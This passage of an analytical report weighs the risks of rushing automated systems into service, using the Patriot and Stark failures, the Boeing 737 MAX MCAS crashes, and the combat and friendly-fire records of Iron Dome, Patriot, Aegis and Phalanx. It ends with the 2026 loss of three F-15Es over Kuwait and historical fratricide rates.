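| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Commission | 3 | 0 |

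The wrongful shots killed 293 people and the missed attacks killed 65. Only 3 of the 293 were American or allied forces, but all 65 were. The totals are the right figures for judging whether automation is safe. The erosion claim is about military advantage, so American and allied deaths are more relevant to it, and the missed attacks caused more of those.

Neither comparison can settle the matter, because these four cases are famous rather than representative, and one airliner accounts for most of the deaths. Better or more active automation could have prevented at most the 65 deaths at Stark and Dhahran, and that figure has to be reduced to allow for the chance that the defense would have failed anyway. The chance of success is unknown for Stark and falls within a very wide range for Dhahran. On the other side, the table leaves out people who died because they had no defense at all. A fair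 test of speed-first adoption has to include at least a rough estimate of those deaths.

### Stark, Dhahran and the three test questions

The crew of Stark knew the main weakness of Phalanx's automatic mode, since Brindel gave it as his reason for not using it. The gun's limited field of fire was also known, so this was not a case of premature fielding. Using Patriot against Scuds was premature, because the crews did not know that their system stopped working after 20 hours. The Army's engineers did not know it at first either. They had the data to work it out for the last two weeks before the Dhahran attack, but as with the misclassifications of 2003, what they had learned did not reach the crews in a usable form.

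Neither failure clearly reduced military effectiveness by more than the system added. A defense that fails to fire usually leaves people about as exposed as they would be without it, whereas one that fires on a friend leaves them worse off. Dhahran therefore shows that Patriot was unreliable, but not that it weakened the Army, unless commanders relied on it and skipped other precautions, such as dispersing or sheltering the troops. GAO does not discuss whether they did. Something similar may have happened on Stark, where, in the Naval Institute's account, the crew assumed that the AWACS plane and its data links were monitoring the airspace.

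Slower fielding would not have helped Stark, which needed a calibrated gun, a repaired tracker and a crew that turned the ship. In Dhahran's case, keeping Patriot out of the war until it was ready would have removed whatever protection it gave elsewhere. A day-long endurance test would have been a very small burden by comparison, and there was time to run one because Patriot had been in service for six years before the deployment.

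## The Boeing 737 MAX: a civilian case of automation rushed to market

Critics of fielding military AI fast cite the Boeing 737 MAX as their civilian example. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing was racing a commercial rival rather than a military enemy, and its financial losses are much easier to measure than the value of an air defense.

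The fullest account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records, and they criticize Boeing harshly. They also draw on the Indonesian and Ethiopian crash investigations and on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators that criticized the design and its certification on many of the same points.

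### A race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

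Boeing also promised airlines that their pilots could switch cheaply from the older 737. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, ranks the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. In July 2014, more than two years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing announced that pilots would need no simulator training.

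The training goal affected the engineering. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B "was a design objective". The committee found that this goal discouraged Boeing from adding some safety features, such as a backup estimate of airspeed, because they might have led the FAA to require simulator sessions. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

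### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. The engines on the previous version cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle tended to raise the nose further. Pilots in a steep test turn also felt the control column slacken, although FAA rules require the force to change smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so the company turned to software.

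MCAS worked as a loop:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. As the nose dropped, the measured angle fell and the software stopped.
4. If the reading was still high, the software could act again.

The loop depends on the sensor, so if a faulty sensor keeps reporting a high angle, the software keeps pushing the nose down even after the nose has dropped.

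Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and for conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and limited it to moving the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so two activations in a row could move the stabilizer by 5 degrees.

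Boeing had already built a safer version for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots stopped it | Pulling back on the stick | Cutting electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches |

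The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000 (an invented figure), MCAS would misfire equally often. If both sensors had to agree, and their faults were independent, it would misfire on one flight in ten billion. Faults are not always independent, since ice can affect both sides of an aircraft, but comparing the sensors would still have blocked false readings from a single bad one.

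Requiring the sensors to agree would also make MCAS fail to act more often, because it would not activate when they disagreed, in this example on about one flight in 50,000. This drawback was small. In a 2014 email, a Boeing employee rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure if the crew got a warning and a "major" one if they did not. A false activation could destroy the aircraft. An air-defense crew has to fear a missed missile as much as a mistaken shot, but a false activation of MCAS was so much more dangerous than a failure to act that the software should have acted only on very strong evidence.

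### Warnings inside Boeing

Boeing's engineers raised both defects before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015 one asked colleagues, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following June, after a test flight in which MCAS kept countering the pilot's adjustments, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not think it was a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that no redesign was needed.

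Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's later documents put the typical reaction at about four seconds, so it may have regarded this pilot as an outlier. But it repeated the ten-second result six times in internal documents without telling the FAA, which did not require Boeing to report it.

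The simulator tests also left out the conditions of a real failure. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggers a stall warning that shakes the control column, and it produces false airspeed and altitude readings while MCAS pushes the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would react to all of this at once. The international panel found no studies supporting the FAA's assumption about pilot reaction times.

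### Removed from the manual

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as something new could complicate certification and add to pilot training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. The description was technically accurate, but it concealed how different MCAS was. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

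Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from regulators. It says its employees repeatedly described the system to the FAA as new, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version in flight tests. The international panel partly supports Boeing, since it found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". But Boeing had given separate groups only fragments of the information and had not updated some of the certification documents after the redesign. No single group at the FAA had complete information about MCAS, and pilots had not been told about it at all.

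### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, riding as a passenger in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

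The next morning a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on 7 November that did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to the airlines three days later, and the aircraft kept flying. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots.

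On 10 March the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard. The airline had received Boeing's message about MCAS four months earlier, so MCAS's omission from the manual cannot fully explain this crash. Telling pilots about the software was not enough for them to survive its failure, at least without simulator practice.

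### Airbus's limits and Boeing's pilots

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how Airbus and Boeing divide control between pilots and software. Airbus lets the pilot steer freely within hard limits, and its software blocks any command that would overstress the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing gives the pilot final authority, so its systems warn against a dangerous command but let a determined pilot carry it out.

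MCAS fitted poorly with Boeing's approach of giving pilots final authority, because the software worked against pilots who did not know it existed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for what pilots have learned from training and experience. MCAS would also have broken one of Airbus's principles, that in normal flight, automation must not work against the pilot's inputs unless safety absolutely requires it.

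The Airbus approach carries a different risk. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, despite repeated stall warnings. Some analysts thought pilots used to Airbus's protections had lost the skills they needed when the automation stopped. Both manufacturers have excellent safety records, and Kahn and her colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The MAX crashes are therefore better evidence against changing the division of control without telling the operators than against any particular division.

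### Blame for the pilots and mechanics

Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to nine contributing factors, not to Boeing alone. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they also blamed a lack of proper pilot training. The FAA revoked the certificate of a Florida repair shop linked to the case.

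These findings reduce Boeing's share of the blame for the first crash but do not excuse the design. Boeing could have known from FAA data that aircraft sensors often fail. CNN counted at least 216 reports in that data since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight, so a bad repair in Florida cannot explain both crashes.

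Boeing was also partly responsible for the training failure. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, report that the Lion Air pilots had never learned how to respond quickly when the flight-control system malfunctioned. Each had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. His first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. Better-prepared crews might have saved both aircraft, as the third pilot saved the Lion Air plane on the flight to Jakarta, but a manufacturer that sells to airlines worldwide has to expect ordinary crews to fly its planes.

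### What the crashes cost Boeing

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020.

| Loss | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the United States | 20 months | The crashes, though regulators also found other faults |
| Boeing's costs by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion | The crashes and the grounding |
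| Southwest's losses on its 34 MAX aircraft | $67,000 per aircraft per day | The grounding |
| Orders and market share lost after early 2020 | No clean figure | The grounding, the pandemic and later quality failures |

The $19 billion figure is the most useful because it predates the pandemic. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing had been making $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it delivered. At that rate, $19 billion equals the profit on about 1,270 to 1,580 aircraft, or 35 to 44 percent of the 3,600 that airlines had ordered when the FAA certified the MAX. Southwest's losses were about $2.3 million a day. Adding them to Boeing's would probably count some of the money twice, since Boeing agreed to compensate the airline.

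Cancelled orders and market share are much weaker evidence. From the spring of 2020, the pandemic left airlines with little use for new aircraft from any manufacturer, so an airline that cancelled a MAX that year might have done so anyway. Comparing Boeing's cancellations with Airbus's over the same months would remove part of the pandemic's effect, but not the effect of differences between their customers. Later losses also reflect other problems, such as the manufacturing fault, unrelated to MCAS, that caused a panel to blow out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Not all of Boeing's decline against Airbus can therefore be attributed to MCAS.

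### Simple software and a strict regulator

MCAS followed fixed rules, like Aegis and Patriot, and was not AI, so the case shows little about how trained models fail. But an engineer found its worst weakness by asking one question, and Boeing still did not fix it, which weakens the hope that a developer under commercial pressure will fix a defect once someone has noticed it. When Teal approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If Boeing's managers could approve a few lines of simple logic without understanding them, a system that nobody can read line by line will probably be harder to manage.

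Civil aviation also has a regulator that can stop a whole fleet from flying. The closest military counterpart in the cases so far is the Air Force's 2003 decision to take away Patriot's authority to fire. Most of Boeing's costs probably came from the grounding, not directly from the two crashes. If the FAA had let the MAX keep flying, Boeing would have lost less money in the short run and more passengers would probably have died. A military at war might tolerate the same accident rate and keep its aircraft in service. The $19 billion is therefore a poor guide to what a similar defect would cost an armed force.

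The FAA, however, did not stop the MAX from entering service too early. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the plane to Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in Boeing's disclosures but no violation of the rules. The Pentagon's reduced testing office may face a similar problem, since an office without enough staff has to rely on what the supplier chooses to show it.

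### What a later aircraft would have cost

The best defense of Boeing's haste is that a late aircraft would have lost orders. In 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing. A completely new Boeing aircraft might not have arrived until the end of the decade. Putting new engines on the 737 was a reasonable response to that pressure, and airlines ordered the re-engined aircraft in large numbers.

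But Boeing could have updated the 737 without relying on a single sensor or leaving MCAS out of the manual. A delay to fix MCAS would have cost Boeing as much as the crashes only if it had lost the company at least 1,270 orders, about five times American's order from Airbus. A delay of a few months seems unlikely to have lost that many, particularly as the tanker already had a version of MCAS that used more than one sensor.

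Boeing could also have afforded the simulator training it was trying to avoid. If it had owed every customer the $1 million per aircraft that it promised Southwest, the bill for 3,600 aircraft would have been $3.6 billion, about a fifth of what the crashes had cost by January 2020. Boeing could not know in 2016 that the crashes would happen. On money alone, paying that bill would have made sense only if it prevented a disaster that had more than a 19 percent chance of happening. A company that thought the risk was lower might have rationally gambled if it ignored the passengers' lives. That reasoning does not justify the single sensor, because comparing two sensors would have changed almost nothing about how pilots flew the aircraft and probably would not have triggered simulator training.

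### The 737 MAX and the three test questions

Boeing's engineers knew about both weaknesses before the MAX entered service, but the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Patriot's crews in 2003 at least knew that their system had an automatic mode, so the MAX is the clearest case of premature fielding so far. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew how MCAS could fail, but they let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix. More than four months later, a second MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

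The harm from the failure far outweighed the benefit of MCAS, which was better handling in conditions that airline pilots seldom meet. It is less certain that the harm outweighed the benefit of the whole aircraft. Based on Moody's estimate, the 3,600 orders were worth $43 billion to $54 billion in profit if Boeing delivered them all, so the program could still have come out ahead after a $19 billion loss. The erosion claim is therefore well supported for how Boeing designed and introduced MCAS, but unproven for its decision to hurry an updated 737 to market.

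More time alone would not have prevented the two crashes. Boeing had nine months between the June 2016 meeting and certification and did not use them to fix MCAS, because its staff had decided that pilots could cope. Comparing the two sensors' readings would probably have prevented both crashes, and a simulator session with a false sensor reading would have shown how badly pilots could struggle. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have saved everyone on the Ethiopian flight, and Boeing later had to pay for a grounding anyway.

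## Combat records of highly automated air defenses

The Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes, the Stark, Dhahran and the 737 MAX all became famous because something went wrong. Nobody convenes a board of inquiry when a battery destroys a missile as intended. Anyone who learns about automated weapons from accident reports will therefore overestimate how often they fail.

The distortion can be large. Suppose investigators study every failed engagement and one successful engagement in a thousand. If a system fails 1 percent of the time, 91 percent of their studies will describe failures. If it fails 10 percent of the time, 99 percent will. A system that fails ten times as often produces nearly the same mix of studies, so readers can infer very little about reliability from the mix.

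Counting every engagement would correct the bias of studying only failures. But governments announce interceptions and classify much of the rest, so supposedly complete records tend to overstate how well these systems perform.

| System and setting | Reported performance | Friendly aircraft hit | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, Israel, since 2011 | About 85 to 90% of the rockets it tried to stop | One drone | Israeli military |
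| Patriot, Ukraine, since 2023 | 37% of ballistic missiles in one month, 6% in the next (all defenses) | One F-16, alleged | Ukrainian air force and officials |
| Aegis ships, Red Sea, October 2023 to January 2025 | 380 engagements, no ship lost | One F/A-18 | US Navy |
| Phalanx, USS Gravely, January 2024 | One missile destroyed | None | US officials |
| Kuwaiti defenses, March 2026 | No usable total | Three F-15Es, probably by a fighter pilot | US Central Command and press reports |

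### Iron Dome

Israel fielded Iron Dome in March 2011 to stop short-range rockets from Gaza. Its radar follows each rocket after launch, and its software predicts where the rocket will land. The battery ignores rockets heading for open ground and saves its interceptors for those that threaten towns or other protected sites.

Iron Dome's success rate depends on which rockets are counted. During eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli military counted about 1,500 rockets fired, 421 intercepted and 58 that landed in urban areas. By that count, Iron Dome stopped 88 percent of the rockets that were either intercepted or landed in urban areas, close to the roughly 85 percent that the military announced. It stopped only 28 percent of all the rockets fired, but many of the others were harmless and it correctly did not fire at them.

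Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had helped to discredit the Army's claims for Patriot in 1991, thought the true rate was below 10 percent. He studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails and found that many approached incoming rockets from the side or from behind, from which they were unlikely to destroy the warhead. His critics replied that amateur videos were not a fair sample. Israel has not published the radar data that could settle the argument.

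Postol's estimate is hard to reconcile with the limited damage. If nine in ten of the 421 interceptions had failed, about 380 more warheads should have landed in or near Israeli towns in eight days, and residents and reporters would have noticed. A very low success rate is therefore unlikely, but this does not confirm 85 percent. The small number of deaths is weaker evidence, since sirens and shelters also save lives.

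Iron Dome has also fired at the wrong targets. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, and in May 2021 it shot down an Israeli military drone. Neither mistake killed anyone. A wasted interceptor costs tens of thousands of dollars, so Israel can accept a low firing threshold that would be reckless near a busy air base.

### Patriot in Ukraine

Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023. On 4 May a battery near Kyiv shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had advertised as impossible to intercept. Ukraine said it shot down six more on the night of 16 May. Russia claimed to have destroyed a Patriot battery in the same attack, but American officials said the battery was damaged and still worked.

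Later interception rates were lower. According to Ukrainian air force data, the country's defenses shot down 37 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 percent in September. A government under attack has little reason to understate its success, so these low figures are more credible than the early claims of perfection. But neither percentage measures how often a Patriot hits the missiles it fires at, because both count missiles aimed at places that no Patriot was protecting, and Ukraine was short of interceptors.

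American intelligence also attributed Ukraine's difficulties in 2025 to changes in the Russian missiles, which had begun to maneuver late in their flight. This is good evidence for Hegseth's argument that a force must update its systems quickly. A Patriot that performed well in 2023 could perform badly two years later without any new defect, because Russia had changed its missiles.

Ukraine may also have lost an aircraft to its own defenses. On 26 August 2024 an F-16 crashed during a large Russian attack, killing the pilot, Oleksii Mes. A member of parliament said a Patriot had shot it down. The president dismissed the air force commander four days after the crash, but the government did not confirm its cause.

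### Aegis and Phalanx in the Red Sea

From October 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. American warships defended against them mainly with Aegis. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, gave the first tally of the munitions the ships had fired. The War Zone's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 of the newer SM-6, a total of 20 missiles of two other types, and 160 shells from 5-inch guns.

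*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (Military.com, 2025) reports that Navy ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 separate engagements. That is one engagement for every round fired. Ships often fire two missiles at one threat, and gun crews usually fire more than one shell, so the figure of 380 is probably a count of rounds.

Navy Matters (2025), a blog often hostile to the Navy, noticed that McLane also claimed "more than 400" targets, which would be more than one for each round. The mismatch may arise because his tally of rounds left out Phalanx and the Navy's aircraft. Aircraft from one carrier group alone had launched 60 air-to-air missiles, according to The War Zone's *770 Weapons Expended By Eisenhower Carrier Strike Group*. Including Phalanx and the aircraft would bring the totals into line. Even so, McLane said the ships had engaged the targets, which does not mean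 they destroyed them, and nobody outside the Navy can calculate a success rate from his figures.

The absence of losses is better evidence. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a chart in a Navy investigation that lists more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces. In Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* (2025), Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, said the Navy had come through with "no losses". If the attempts were independent and none sank or disabled a ship, the chance that any one attempt would do so was probably below 1.5 percent. Aegis was only partly responsible for this record, because some Houthi weapons missed on their own and aircraft shot down others.

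On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, a defense official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). American ships had stopped earlier missiles at least eight miles away, according to a CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile flying at the speed of an Exocet covers eight miles in about 40 seconds and one mile in about five. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, calls the shootdown the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

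On the Stark in 1987, the same type of gun had been on stand-by. The Gravely episode shows that the gun can stop a missile when it is ready, but one success in one known attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The official would not explain why the Gravely had not stopped the missile farther out. If its longer-range weapons had fired and missed, then one automated defense failed before the gun succeeded.

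Friendly aircraft were at risk throughout. In February 2024 the crew of the German frigate Hessen, which does not carry Aegis, failed to identify an American Reaper drone and fired two missiles at it. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea. In December 2024 an Aegis cruiser fired at crewed friendly aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg joined it four days later to direct the strike group's air and missile defense. On 21 December the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

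Shortly before midnight GMT, two Navy F/A-18s that had been on refueling duty were approaching the carrier to land. Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain, Justin Hodges, ordered an SM-2 fired at each. The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew lit their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

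The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Several findings concern equipment. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down that evening from about six until just after nine. The crew had it back more than two hours before they fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. However, the investigators also listed a continuing fault in the position reports.

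The IFF faults were more directly to blame. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the week before the shootdown, and five more in the last five hours. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, misdates the investigation's release by eight months, so his details should be treated with some caution. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports that the system failed often and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. They treated the missing replies as evidence about the aircraft, although the fault was on their own ship.

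A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the surface fleet. More than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. After the shootdown, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting several faults it had found in the Aegis software. The 200 SM-2s and SM-6s fired in the Red Sea cost up to about $640 million at the prices in Task & Purpose, roughly twelve times as much.

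Too little training together made the equipment faults harder to catch. Gettysburg had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The ships had practiced together for two days before the deployment, and one of the group's officials complained that they never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. Shukla writes that for the strike on Yemen, the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the fighters that would defend the group.

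Command was also divided between an officer aboard the carrier, who controlled the fighters, and Gettysburg, which controlled the missiles. When the Houthis attacked early, commanders sent jets from the strike to help defend the ships, which surprised Hodges. His crew later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labeled the two F/A-18s "unknown".

The group worked by "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior stops him. Automatic mode works on the same principle, and command by negation failed in the same way, because nobody stopped the shot in time. The second missile followed about 40 seconds after the first. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to hold fire.

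Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* gives the wording as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had already relieved Hodges in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the equipment and training problems.

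Working IFF would probably have saved the jet, but the crew had other evidence that it was friendly. The first F/A-18 was flying at about 300 knots, half the speed of an Exocet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. As on the Vincennes, people decided to fire, and correct information was available somewhere in the force. Aegis had recorded the right IFF code in 1988, but in 2024 the IFF equipment was failing.

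The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the IFF and data-link faults, although the Navy was paying to fix them across the fleet. A buyer of automated weapons who read only the summary would conclude that the crew needed more practice and would not learn about the software problems.

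The shootdown also gives some support to the erosion claim. Shukla writes that the Navy sharply reduced flight operations afterwards and tightened its missile-defense procedures, but he gives no figures, and the group went on fighting into the spring. It lost two more F/A-18s. One fell from the hangar deck when the carrier turned to evade a ballistic missile and the jet's brakes failed, and the other went into the sea when an arresting wire broke. In all, the group lost one jet to Gettysburg, two to mechanical failures and none to Houthi fire.

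### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A larger friendly-fire loss occurred in the 2026 war with Iran. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, the third day of the war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six aircrew ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake.

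Many people took this to mean ground-based missiles and suspected Kuwait's Patriots. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the consensus was that a Patriot was responsible. The article put the loss at nearly $250 million, compared it with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and warned about handing judgment to machines.

By then the Wall Street Journal had reported a different cause, citing sources who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets (EurAsian Times, *Hornet Downs Eagles*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the same from its own sources. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm the report, but said the damage to one jet was consistent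 with a missile from another plane.

CENTCOM's wording may still be accurate, since a fighter hunting drones is part of a country's air defenses. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft while the investigation continued. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cited congressional data that attribute three of the war's four F-15E losses to friendly fire, but noted that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification. The pilot's responsibility is therefore well reported but not an official finding.

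If the reports are right, the critics chose a poor example, because one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in a few minutes than every Patriot battery did in the 2003 war. His jet's radar and missiles were also heavily automated, but he picked the targets and fired. The day before, an Iranian drone had hit a base in Kuwait and killed six Americans, according to EurAsian Times. As with the Stark and the Vincennes, the failure to stop one attack may have made the next defender readier to shoot, though nobody has shown that it influenced this pilot.

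The six deaths resulted from an error of omission by someone's defenses, but they don't show how well air defenses performed in the war as a whole. Measuring that would require the number of missiles and drones that threatened defended places and the number stopped. USAID OIG's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury* (2026) announced a first joint report on the operation for the fall. Until auditors examine the figures, announced interception rates from this war deserve no more trust than the Army's claims of 1991.

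### Fratricide without automation

The Kuwait shootdown was not the first of its kind. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi aircraft and destroyed both, killing 26 people. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 of 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers, or 16 percent. By comparison, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, when about 41,000 sorties were flown.

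But Sicily, like the Vincennes incident, is famous because it was a disaster. It was one of the worst nights in the history of anti-aircraft gunnery, so comparing it with Patriot's whole record in Iraq would repeat the selection error, this time in favor of automation.

Historians' estimates of the overall friendly fire rate differ widely. Charles Shrader's 1982 study *Amicicide* put friendly fire at less than 2 percent of American battle casualties in the twentieth century. Kenneth Steinweg, an Army colonel, argued in 1995 that the figure was 10 to 15 percent. Shrader relied largely on incidents that units had reported, and units often don't notice such incidents or prefer not to report them. Steinweg gave more weight to wartime surveys in which medical teams traced the source of each wound, so his estimate seems closer to the truth, although the surveys covered only a few campaigns. New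 Lines Magazine gives no source for its figure of "up to 20%".

All these figures are shares of casualties, so they rise when the enemy does little harm. Patriot's 18 percent in 2003 similarly depended on how few missiles Iraq fired. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 percent. The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait make up 75 percent of F-15E losses in the Iran war mainly because Iran shot down so few of the aircraft.

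Many of the friendly-fire deaths in the 1991 Gulf War came from crews who looked at a vehicle through a sight and fired. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) investigates one case, in which an Apache helicopter crew misidentified two American ground vehicles despite having a magnified picture of them, then attacked and killed two soldiers.

None of the historical studies gives the number of mistaken shots per encounter with friendly forces, which a fair comparison would require. The available evidence is also biased against automated systems, because a Patriot or an Aegis ship records what it fires at, while many mistaken rifle and artillery shots leave no record. Removing automation does not eliminate fratricide, but the historical evidence cannot establish whether automation makes it more or less common.

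### Why saturation attacks need automation

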